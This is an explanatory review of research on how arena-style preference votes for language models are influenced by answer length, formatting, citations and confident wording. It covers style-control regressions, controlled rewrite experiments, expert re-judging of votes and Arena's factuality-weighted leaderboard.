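Code blocks helped in coding and hurt in writing, which explains why their overall effect was close to zero. Bold text had no clear benefit in translation, where the user mainly wants the translated text. These results are rough because the researchers assigned requests to tasks by keyword, and about a third of the requests matched none. Still, the differences between tasks suggest that voters respond to whether the formatting suits the task, rather than simply liking decoration.

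Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used 241,768 Arena comparisons and allowed preferences to depend on the content of the prompt. Bold text, tables and lists helped responses most when people wanted information or practical guidance. Complex language helped in maths and coding but mostly hurt in practical guidance.

### How far the French ranking moves

The Compar:IA ratings are similar overall before and after adjusting for the five formatting features (correlation 0.985), but some models' ranks changed a lot. Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 15th, while GPT-5.3, which writes more concisely, rose from 45th to 27th. When the adjustment also included length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which fell 48, and GPT-5.3, which rose 43.

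Such large changes in rank are possible with modest coefficients because many models have similar ratings, so a shift of 20 or 30 points can move a model past many others. Only 5.3% of the votes were between two models whose order changed when the researchers adjusted for formatting.

Compar:IA's public leaderboard adjusts for length and formatting by default. On 27 July 2026, turning the adjustment on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. A reader's prior belief that GPT-5.3 is the better model isn't evidence that the adjustment works, though it would make the adjusted ranking more convincing to that reader. The adjusted ranking also has oddities, such as placing the small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

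### Two explanations for the same coefficients

One explanation for these results is that form sways voters regardless of content. The tenant prefers the letter with neat headings and would have liked it just as much with worse advice in it. In that case, style control removes a bias. Another explanation is that better answers are also better organised. A model that correctly identifies the tenant's problem can list the dates, put the deadline in bold and cover the duty to repair, and its letter is longer because it is more complete. Style control then removes part of the model's real advantage.

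Regression can't separate these explanations because nobody has measured the quality of the content. When a formula leaves out something that affects votes, the features that go with it absorb its effect. Roughly:

measured coefficient = direct effect of form + (effect of quality × difference in quality that comes with the form)

A 19.0% rise in the odds is an increase of about 0.17 in the log-odds. This could be entirely a direct effect of bold text. It could also arise with no direct effect if one standard deviation more quality raised the log-odds by 0.58 and answers with one standard deviation more bold text were 0.3 standard deviations better on average (0.58 × 0.3 = 0.17). Both cases would produce the same votes, so collecting more votes would not show which is correct.

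Including each model's identity accounts for one model being better than another in general, but not for the same model writing a better answer to one request than to the next. LMSYS gave the example of explaining the reasoning step by step, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

Coefficients can mislead, as the one for loading time shows. Scale AI included loading time in its version of style control and found that voters preferred slower answers. People probably don't enjoy waiting. The company suggested that voters take the delay as a sign of careful thought, or that something unmeasured explains the pattern. Adjusting for loading time moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. If reasoning improved the model's answers, the adjustment penalised it for what made them better. Caoui found that reasoning models did worse than their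 benchmark scores would predict and attributed this to users disliking the wait, but this is also a guess because the Arena data do not record waiting times.

Caoui's use of benchmark scores is a reasonable way to bring content into the formula. By this method, better capabilities account for 71% of the increase in what users gained from language models for coding between 2024 and 2025. For practical guidance, improvements in tone, readability and formatting account for 44% to 47% of the increase. But a benchmark score describes a model, and the formula still lacks information about individual answers. If a letter happened to get the tenant's situation right, the method would still attribute its success to whatever formatting it used.

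Further checks by Zilinskas and colleagues on their own votes were equally inconclusive. Models that use more formatting have higher raw ratings (a correlation of 0.60), which is consistent with either explanation. Bold text helped low-rated models more (20.3%) than high-rated ones (13.5%), which might mean that weak models gain more from looking organised, but the researchers had used the same votes to decide which models were weak.

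### Does adjusting bring rankings closer to capability?

Bold text doesn't raise a model's score on answer-key benchmarks or code tests. If formatting only distracts voters, removing its influence should make an arena ranking agree better with these tests. Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of the Compar:IA ranking with seven such tests. The numbers below are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

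| Benchmark | Models | Raw votes | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

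The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less well than the raw ranking on all seven tests. The fully adjusted ranking did worse on six and better only on Aider Polyglot, a test of code editing. This is some evidence that formatting is not pure bias, since adjusting for it seems to remove a little information about capability.

The evidence is weak, though. Every confidence interval for the difference between the raw and formatting-adjusted rankings includes zero, and seven results in the same direction are weaker evidence than they seem because the benchmarks share many of the same models. The largest comparison, with the Epoch Capabilities Index, doesn't include GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved a long way on the public leaderboard. The benchmarks also mostly cover maths, science and programming. A model could excel at them and still write the tenant a poor letter, so they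 are an imperfect standard for judging a ranking based on everyday requests.

By contrast, agreement with Arena's raw overall ranking rose slightly after the formatting adjustment, from 0.792 to 0.800, but this difference was not significant either. The researchers recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side so that readers can see how much a model's position depends on presentation. This seems right given the results, and it is more cautious than showing one version by default.

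### Short answers that look alike

Voters don't always favour the longer answer. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested how well 15 models handle social situations, such as a strained meeting between two former colleagues. Each model played a character, reasoned about what the people in the scene were thinking, and gave a spoken reply of one to three sentences. The longer answer won only 51.05% of comparisons. By contrast, answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won about 77% of decisive votes in Scale AI's arena.

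Several things about Social Arena could explain the difference. Wang and colleagues paid trained annotators, had at least three of them judge each pair, and gave them detailed criteria. The annotators had to justify each choice by pointing to specific content and could not use vague praise such as "more thorough". The task also left no room for elaborate formatting.

The simplest explanation is that the answers were almost equally long. The median difference was 3 tokens, too few to affect a vote. The result shows that an arena can avoid a length advantage by asking for short answers of similar length. It provides little evidence about whether careful annotators would resist a much longer answer, because they rarely saw one. Short replies also suit a conversation between friends better than a request for a report.

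### Search answers and citations

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025 on answers from models that search the web and link to their sources, and applied the same kind of formula. The coefficient for length was 0.334, so one standard deviation more length raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 58%. On requests for a single fact, the coefficient was 0.156, which raises the chance to only 54%. People seem to want less text when they ask a simple question, which again suggests that they value longer answers partly for the information in them.

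Answers with more citations also did better, with a coefficient of 0.209 (55%). Answers that cited programming sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better than others with the same number of citations, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. Miroyan and colleagues looked at rejected answers that cited Wikipedia and suggested that its articles were often too broad for the question, or out of date for requests about current events. In one example, a user asking about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet with more recent information.

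The study's most worrying result is that voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. For about 800 conversations, the study used a language model to split each answer into claims and classify whether the page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, while contradicting citations had no detectable effect.

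Voters' preference for answers with more irrelevant citations is the strongest sign in the vote records that appearance can affect votes independently of substance. An irrelevant link gives the reader no reason to believe a claim, but it looks the same as a useful link to anyone who doesn't open it. The preference is not proof, because answers with more irrelevant citations also make more claims, and voters may have liked the extra information. Separating these explanations would require adding irrelevant links to an otherwise unchanged answer and seeing whether people then prefer it.

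Citations also complicate the choice of what to adjust for. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company returned to unadjusted ratings as the default for its search leaderboard in August 2025, after noticing that style affected search answers differently from ordinary chat, and kept them as the default while it studied these effects. Many people use search because they want sources they can check, but a formula that removed all credit for citations would treat a well-sourced answer and an unsourced one as if they had the same number of links.

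## Experiments that change the presentation of an answer

Suppose a researcher copies the firm draft of the tenant's letter, keeping the same sentences but putting the dates in a list and the deadline in bold. People see both versions in random order and choose one. If they reliably choose the formatted version, the formatting must be the reason, because nothing else differs. Vote records don't contain this comparison, which is why Zilinskas and colleagues could not separate bias from answer quality.

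These experiments compare two versions of an answer with equally good content, so any difference in votes comes from the form. In practice, an edit rarely changes only the form. A model told to lengthen an answer may add facts, and a model told to sound cautious may leave some out. Even a perfect edit would not show that a preference for lists is a bias, since a list may help a tenant notice a wrong date. To find out, researchers also have to test what people understood or whether they completed their task.

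People often group three separate properties under the word "style". Clarity is how well a reader understands the text. Structure is its visible organisation, such as lists, headers and bold type. Confidence is how sure the text sounds. A letter to a landlord can have neat headings and still leave the landlord unsure what to do, or it can sound confident and give the wrong legal deadline.

### Confident wording and missed errors

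Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of confident wording on 1,500 answers from five language models. The models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. They had hidden instructions to write authoritatively, cautiously, in simple language or in complex language, except in a baseline version. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, marked the errors in each answer. Because the instructions might have changed how many errors the answers contained, the researchers also checked a subset of 300 themselves.

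| Version | Answers with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers missed errors in every version, although they had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They flagged errors in the cautious answers at a little over half the researchers' rate, but in the assertive answers at less than a tenth of it. Complex language did not have this effect, as workers flagged errors at between a fifth and a quarter of the researchers' rate whether the language was simple, complex or unchanged.

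These numbers are rough because each of the researchers' percentages is based on only about 60 answers, from a total of 300 across five versions. The gap between 20.3% and 24.6% is therefore two or three answers. The content also varied, because the models wrote each version from scratch. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Comparing the crowd with the researchers accounts for different numbers of errors, but not for the possibility that the errors in one version were easier to spot.

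An attention check in an earlier part of the study suggests that a general impression of an answer affects how people judge its facts. The researchers paired some answers with the wrong question. Workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though the pairing did not change whether the statements were true.

Separate groups of workers rated the answers' overall quality and assertiveness, and the two ratings were strongly correlated (0.68). Better answers may also sound more confident, so this correlation doesn't show that an assertive tone wins votes. A cleaner test would collect votes on versions of an answer that make the same claims and differ only in words such as "definitely" and "possibly". It would also have to record which claims were true, since a confident tone is useful to readers when the claims are correct.

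### Long wrong answers and short correct ones

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) tested length against accuracy. GPT-4 wrote twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. The versions were about 50 or 100 words long and contained no errors, one minor factual error, several minor factual errors, several major factual errors, spelling mistakes or grammatical mistakes. The researchers then checked the answers by hand and edited them where GPT-4 had not followed instructions.

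In the study, 377 crowd workers judged 5,280 comparisons, and 20 experts judged a sample of 200. The experts had to hold a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country, so they were well-educated readers rather than specialists. The table gives Elo ratings for four of the versions.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
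| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, short | 937 | 832 |

The crowd's ratings imply that a long answer with major errors would beat a short correct one in 58% of votes, while the experts' ratings imply that the short correct answer would win 69%. Some of the errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

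The experts also preferred length, rating the long correct answer 133 points above the short one, compared with 121 points for the crowd. But they penalized errors much more heavily, with major errors lowering a long answer's rating by 270 points, compared with only 66 for the crowd. Each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, however, so chance could easily move one of their ratings by 50 points.

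Many of the crowd workers were probably not checking the facts at all. They are unlikely to have noticed the errors and decided that detail mattered more, because when Wu and Aji asked about accuracy separately in a second round of the study, the crowd rated short correct answers 963 and short answers with several major errors 955. An arena visitor who needs the answer may read more carefully than someone paid per comparison, but may know no more about the subject.

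### Adding one feature to the same answer

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to changing form alone. GPT-4o answered 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, then rewrote each answer to add one feature, such as greater length, while changing nothing else. It then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that both versions would have the small wording changes that any rewrite can introduce.

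The researchers made 100 pairs for each of five features. For flattery, they used questions that express an opinion, such as one asking whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. Three people judged each pair and could declare a tie. The majority decided the result, and the table leaves out pairs with no majority for either version.

| Added feature | Pairs with a winner | Share won by the version with more of the feature |
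|---|---|---|
| Structure | 95 | 89.5% |
| Flattery | 85 | about 50% |
| Length | 89 | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 91 | 20.9% |

People strongly favoured structure, disliked padding and jargon, and were evenly divided on flattery. The fifth feature was vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. The questions were about research on language processing, so the researchers who ran the experiment judged these pairs themselves. They chose the vague answer much less often than reward models, which chose it about 61% of the time. Because the researchers knew what they were testing, this result is weaker evidence than the other four.

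The percentages look more extreme than arena win rates because they count the majority vote of three judges on each pair. If every judge had an 80% chance of choosing the structured answer, the majority would choose it in about 90% of pairs. By the same calculation, the 33.7% for length corresponds to about 39% of individual votes.

The length result is the most useful for interpreting arena votes. Longer answers usually win on live platforms, but in this experiment people preferred the shorter version about two to one when the extra length was meant to add no information. This supports the idea that long answers win in arenas partly because they contain more. However, the edits did not isolate length perfectly. In the paper's example, the longer answer about exercise adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. Its wording is also much harder to read, so some judges may have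 been rejecting that rather than the length.

The results for jargon show why the experiment was necessary. The researchers also examined 2,500 ordinary preference records from the data used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, which could suggest a slight preference for jargon. In the experiment, people rejected the answer with jargon in four pairs out of five. Answers with jargon probably come more often from capable models or respond to technical questions, and both could help them win. The ordinary records understated the preference for structure, which was 65.5% there and 89.5% in the experiment.

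The 89.5% figure may be higher than it would be in everyday use. The instructions asked judges to pay close attention to content and formatting, which may have made them notice lists more than they otherwise would. The questions were short requests for information, and lists suit those better than they suit tasks like writing a letter to a landlord. GPT-4o was told to make the answer "more structured", so it could have improved the order of the points too. It is also unclear how the researchers produced the plain versions, because the appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be, probably through a copying error.

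The study is still the best evidence here that people favour visible structure for its own sake. Nobody tested whether readers of the list found a fact faster or remembered more, so the study doesn't show whether the structure helped them. A list could also make reasoning harder to follow by dropping the words that connect its points.

Presentation includes how text appears on the screen. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) reports an experiment with AI writing tools. Participants found a medium speed most comfortable, often because they could read along as the text appeared. The style in which text appeared also affected how people judged its quality, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Two models in an arena may produce text at different speeds, and the difference could influence votes even if the finished answers were identical.

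### What people say they want

Economists distinguish stated preferences, what people say they value, from revealed preferences, what their choices show they value. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the two using data from late 2023. In a survey, 1,396 people scored the importance of seven qualities from 0 to 100, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Helpfulness (90), factuality (89) and fluency (87) had the highest average importance scores.

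Length was the measured feature most strongly associated with the ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. Among answers to the same request, one standard deviation more length was associated with 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.7 points for relevance to the request and 1.9 for lists and headings. Participants had given safety an average importance of 80, but cautious phrases made almost no difference to the ratings.

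These are only associations, as in the arena records. The median answer was only 57 words long, so longer answers may have contained more information. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, which may or may not have been accurate.

Part of the gap between what people said they valued and how they rated answers comes from how the researchers measured the qualities, so the gap alone doesn't show that people don't know what they want. Factual content, for example, was measured by the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words, which doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones. On average across the seven qualities, people who cared more about a quality did not reward answers noticeably more for scoring higher on its stand-in measure. They did give relatively higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong on that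 quality. People's stated values were therefore related to their ratings, but not through features that a program can easily count.

Specific requests were more informative. Participants who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. This held when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. They found explicit requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%, but their method missed many indirect requests. This suggests that developers would learn more by asking users how long an answer should be than by asking how much they value helpfulness.

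The reasons participants gave for choosing their favourite answer closely followed how they perceived it and had very little to do with its measured length. Someone who says they chose an answer because it was informative may be describing their impression correctly without knowing what produced it. An arena that asked voters for reasons would therefore have trouble detecting the influence of length from their replies.

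### Whether clearer text helps readers understand

The strongest evidence that clarity is more than a matter of taste comes from *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment at Google with 4,563 people. It used 31 passages on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Participants read either the original text or a version that Google's Gemini models had simplified with the aim of keeping all the information. Everyone then answered multiple-choice questions, which the researchers had written without seeing the simplified text.

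Simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 1.6 to 6.3 percentage points). The gain was 14.6 points for biomedical papers and much smaller in most other subjects. The gain was about the same when participants couldn't look back at the text, so simplification did more than make the answers easier to find.

Readers of the simplified text also felt more confident in their answers and found the task easier. Confidence rose clearly in more subjects than accuracy did, so readers can feel that they understand better without answering more questions correctly. This matters for preference votes because voters usually have only that feeling to judge by.

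In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) gave 150 crowd workers summaries of 50 medical research abstracts. Each abstract had one summary by a person and six by a language model. Workers rated the human and machine summaries about equally for simplicity, coherence and most other qualities, but they answered more comprehension questions correctly after reading the human ones. Readability formulas were also misleading, because they scored the machine summaries as easier to read.

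Some workers were careless, which weakens the finding that the ratings were equal, because careless ratings make any two texts look alike. Only 459 of the 1,346 complete responses passed stricter checks on attention and timing, but the main comparison used all 1,346. Carelessness would also tend to hide a difference in comprehension, so the difference that still appeared is more convincing. Among the 459 responses that passed, higher ratings went with slightly better comprehension. Readers' opinions therefore contained some information about clarity, but not enough to reveal the advantage of the human summaries.

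Newer models may write better summaries. In a blinded trial, *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, assessors rated the model's summaries as more readable than the human ones. They considered two thirds of the model's summaries good enough to accompany a review submitted to a journal, compared with one third of the human summaries. However, these were subjective assessments, which did not reflect the difference in comprehension in Guo's study.

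Preference and comprehension can also improve together. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training read three expert-written summaries of health research. For three other studies, they first asked a chatbot questions and then read a summary tailored to those questions. They understood the tailored summaries better and rated them higher. Preference voting should be able to detect this kind of benefit, because readers know what they need explained.

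The cause is uncertain because everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice may have helped with the later ones. The conversation with the chatbot may also have taught participants something before they read the summary. Chan and colleagues also found that personalisation can increase the risk of made-up claims and of reinforcing a reader's existing biases. Participants could rate whether a summary seemed faithful to the research, but their ratings don't confirm that it was.

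None of these experiments asked readers to choose between two versions of the same text and then tested what they had learned from each, so it is still unclear how often voters choose the answer they understand better. The tenant's case would need another measure, such as whether the landlord understood the letter and repaired the heating.

### Clear prose that divides readers on trust

Making text clearer doesn't always make people trust it more. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 edit 200 passages from research papers, using requests that scientists commonly make, such as to polish a text or make it more coherent. Twenty researchers in language processing each compared 20 of the originals with their edited versions, and two people judged each pair.

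The readers found the edited passages clearer, with an effect size of 0.38 (the average preference divided by its standard deviation), and somewhat more exciting, at 0.26. The effect for trustworthiness was only 0.10 and just missed statistical significance. Although this average was nearly even, some readers clearly trusted the human originals more, while others strongly favoured the edited versions. A single vote for the better passage would have combined these judgements.

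Trust may depend on the kind of document. In *Optimization of University Counseling Consent Forms With Large Language Models*, ten readers gave forms rewritten by GPT-5 higher average scores than the originals for clarity (3.78 against 2.98) and trustworthiness (3.72 against 3.30). A student may well trust a consent form more when it plainly explains what will happen. The study reports these scores under the heading of reading comprehension, but they are opinions about the forms, and a reader could rate a form highly while misunderstanding it.

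Neither study shows that confident wording was responsible, because the edits changed many aspects of the text. The scientists could sometimes guess which passage a model had edited, so their attitudes to AI may also have influenced their ratings. Miletić and Falk interviewed five of the scientists afterwards and found that they generally viewed machine writing negatively, even though the group's ratings had favoured it overall.

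## Checks of votes against experts and facts

Researchers wrote or edited most of the answers in these experiments and recruited people to judge them, so the results may not apply to votes that users cast on answers to their own requests. Other studies start from votes that users have already cast. In some, a second person judges the same pair of answers, and in others, researchers check whether the claims in the answers are true.

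### Second opinions on chat votes

For the 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena, LMSYS drew a random sample of 160 votes in which GPT-4-Turbo faced one of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley, serving as experts, judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote which. They looked up facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on a typical pair. The table shows how often two people chose the same result.

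| Who agreed | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |

LMSYS concluded that experts agree with each other somewhat more than with voters, mostly because voters make mistakes or overlook factual errors. It attributed disagreement between experts to requests with no single right answer. The results against Llama-2-13B fit this explanation well. But against GPT-3.5-Turbo, expert 2 agreed with the voters more often than with expert 1.

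These percentages are also less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the comparisons. Voters preferred it to Llama-2-13B 81.2% of the time, and expert 1 preferred it 89.4% of the time. Two people who picked it at random at those rates would agree on about 75% of pairs (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106), which is more than the 72.8% in the table. This calculation assumes that every judgement named a winner, and chance agreement would be lower if some were ties.

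The win rates are more informative. Both experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo to each rival more often than the voters did. Its lead over Llama-2-13B was about 250 rating points based on the votes, but 370 and 330 based on the two experts' choices. Random mistakes by voters would have this effect, since they bring models' ratings closer together without changing the order. Mistakes that consistently favour one model's habits, such as writing long answers, could change the order, but this would be hard to detect with models this far apart.

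Agreement was lower for answers from models that search the web. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 pairs from Search Arena to check that users were not voting at random. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about nine percentage points either way.

### Votes cast after running the code

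Someone who asks an ordinary arena for a photo gallery website gets two long blocks of code, and both may look fine. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena that runs both programs and shows the results side by side. Voters can click the buttons, fill in the forms and edit the code before they choose. The site shows the results only after both programs have finished, so a faster model gains no advantage.

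The researchers randomly sampled 470 of the 4,731 votes from multi-turn conversations in which the code had run. Two programmers with more than five years' experience then ran all the code again, tried out the results and voted within ten minutes. One agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, an average of 83.2%. They also agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, so the experts differed from the voters about as much as they differed from each other.

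Zhuo and colleagues also report a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. The experts' kappas with the voters were 0.61 and 0.72, and their kappa with each other was 0.67. Chance agreement, calculated from these numbers, was only about 50%, so an 80% agreement rate is much better evidence here than it would be for the lopsided comparisons on Chatbot Arena.

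Running the code helps because voters can see that a program fails even if they don't know why. The remaining disagreements mostly involved pairs of working programs that handled inputs, error messages or clicks differently. One voter may find a fault by typing nonsense into a date field, which another voter never tries.

The researchers did not collect votes on the same programs from voters who couldn't run them, so the study doesn't show how much running the programs improved the votes. The voters may also have been unusually skilled. The researchers advertised the site in open-source communities and recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience, who received detailed guidelines.

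Most users also tested programs only briefly. Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which users interacted with a running program, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less. In that time, a user can notice a blank page or a dead button, but not a security flaw or a calculation that goes wrong once in a thousand cases.

The closest equivalent for ordinary text is a fact-checking tool. In February 2026, a help page from Arena (2026) described an experimental button that has several models cross-check each factual claim in an answer. The button would help a voter judge a claim about housing law if the voter used it and the models were right, but it could not test whether a letter would persuade a landlord.

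### A review that rejected half the votes

Surge AI was much more critical after reviewing 500 votes from the same leaderboard. It disagreed with 52% of them and argued that voters skim for two seconds and reward length, bold headers and emoji. Surge AI sells labelling by human experts, so it has a commercial interest in showing that free votes from the public are poor. Its post doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who judged them or how it treated ties. It also gives no measurements to support the two-second claim.

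If the reviewers picked a winner in every pair, their 52% disagreement with the votes is about what random voting would produce. But random voting would also give every model about the same rating, and Arena's ratings differ by hundreds of points. The reviewers should therefore have agreed with more of the votes in a random sample that covered models of very different strength.

Surge AI may have picked votes that looked wrong, or votes between closely matched models. It may also have counted a "tie" or "both are bad" as a disagreement whenever its reviewers preferred one answer. About a third of Arena votes are of these two kinds, so that choice alone could change the result considerably.

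The post's two examples are more convincing than its headline number. In one, voters preferred an answer that placed a line of Dorothy's in *The Wizard of Oz* at her first sight of the Emerald City instead of her arrival in Oz. In the other, they preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so a baker who used the round pan instead would have nearly twice as much batter as it can hold. Surge AI guesses that this answer won because it looked more confident.

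Commenters disagreed about the cause in the Hacker News thread *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, where jumploops shared the review. One concluded that the average person is no longer smart enough to help improve AI models. Another replied that unpaid people could do it with a little effort but don't care enough to read closely. A third doubted that money would help, because paid workers try to maximise their pay rather than the quality of the results. Wu and Aji's experiment supports the third commenter, since their paid crowd workers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones.

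### What a second judge doesn't know

An expert who judges the vote again does not know about the tenant's lease renewal, and may well choose the firm letter when the tenant chose the friendly one. The study would then record a disagreement even though neither made a mistake. Miroyan and colleagues stress that only the original user knows the intent behind a request, so they treat the winning answer as the one that suited that user, not as the correct one.

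*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimated how much tastes vary between users by fitting a statistical model to English-language Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. The average user slightly preferred answers with a table, but an estimated 42% of users preferred answers without one, and an estimated 46% disliked emoji.

The researchers then simulated a service that collects answers from ten models and delivers one of them. When the service chose using only the request and the answers, its choice beat the best single model's answer 54% of the time. When it also used the user's tastes, this rose to 65%. An expert who relabels votes sees only the request and the answers, and so misses much of what makes one answer suit the user better.

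These results come from simulated users, and the researchers treated each vote as if it came from a different person. Some of the variation they attribute to taste could therefore come from one person wanting different things on different days, which a second judge would be equally unable to detect.

Experts may disagree with a careful voter because they don't know what the voter needed the answer for, so the disagreement rate doesn't measure careless voting. To separate carelessness from missing context, an arena could ask users to write down what they need the answer for before they vote, then show that note to the experts.

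A false claim is easier to assess because it is false no matter who asked, so a checker can find the error without knowing anything about the user. For example, if an answer tells a baker that two pans of different sizes are the same size, it is wrong whatever the baker's circumstances. Voting for an answer that contains an error can still be reasonable if the error is trivial and the other answer is useless.

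### How much accuracy affects votes

Fradkin and colleagues also tested whether more accurate answers win more votes. They had a language model, GLM 5.2, score the factual accuracy of 256,634 Arena answers from 0 to 10, and added the scores to their formula for predicting votes. Each estimate below is for two answers that are alike in length, formatting, tone and the model that wrote them, except for the difference shown.

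| Difference between the answers | Share of decisive votes for the first |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 57% |
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |

Accuracy affected votes more than any other feature did, but mainly because voters avoided very inaccurate answers. One standard deviation of extra length helped an answer about as much as raising its accuracy score from 6 to 10. Accuracy also mattered less for the kinds of request where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win.

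An estimated 16% of users gave accuracy no weight, assuming that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. The data fit equally well if 10% of users mildly prefer inaccurate answers, but it seems more likely that some users did not notice errors.

The accuracy scores also contain errors. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, rescored a sample of the answers. When the researchers grouped the scores into low, middle and high, the two models agreed on an estimated 81% of answers, but they often disagreed about those in the middle. Random errors make accuracy look less important than it is, because some answers that scored 7 were as accurate as those that scored 10.

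The apparent effect of length may also partly reflect the value of completeness, which the accuracy scores don't measure. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) comes closer to measuring it, using a program that scored answers in about 7,000 Search Arena comparisons by breaking them into individual facts and looking for the important ones that a good answer should contain. These scores correlated significantly with users' votes, which is some evidence that voters reward useful content, though a statistically significant correlation can still be weak.

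### Arena's factuality ranking

The leaderboard that Arena introduced in July 2026 combines votes with automated fact-checking. The method starts with a random sample of comparisons. A program extracts the separate claims in each answer and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. For example, it keeps a claim about the US president's age but not an opinion on whether the president is doing a good job.

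AI agents with access to web search then estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims that it has already verified, so that about 80% of the claims with an estimate of 80% should be true. Next, it averages the probabilities for each answer and turns the difference into a result between 0 and 1:

factuality result for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t_A − t_B) / T))

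Here t_A and t_B are the average probabilities for the two answers, and T is a constant that controls how strongly a difference between them affects the result. The formula uses the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model, so equal averages give a tie. Arena chose T so that the factuality results vary as much as people's votes do.

Some answers make no claims that can be checked. Suppose one draft of a tenant's letter cites a legal deadline for repairing the heating, and the other only asks for a plumber. The draft that cites the deadline loses on factuality if the deadline is wrong and ties if it is right, so the other draft is not penalized for leaving it out. When neither answer makes a checkable claim, the comparison counts only as an ordinary vote.

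Finally, the computer looks for the ratings that best fit the votes and the factuality results together. It minimises a weighted sum:

(1 − w) × misfit to the votes + w × misfit to the factuality results

The weight on factual accuracy, w, is 25% by default. At 0% the ranking would depend only on votes, and at 100% only on facts. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that 25% is enough to keep an unreliable model from scoring high while still respecting people's preferences. A ranking based entirely on facts would reward models for making almost no claims, because they would then make few false ones. The adjustment is off unless users turn it on.

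Arena applied the method to more than 2 million claims:

| | Text Arena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons checked | about 130,000 | about 40,000 |
| Claims checked | over 1.3 million | over 700,000 |
| Comparisons with a checkable claim | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per answer | 5 | nearly 10 |
| Claims rated true | 87% | 89% |

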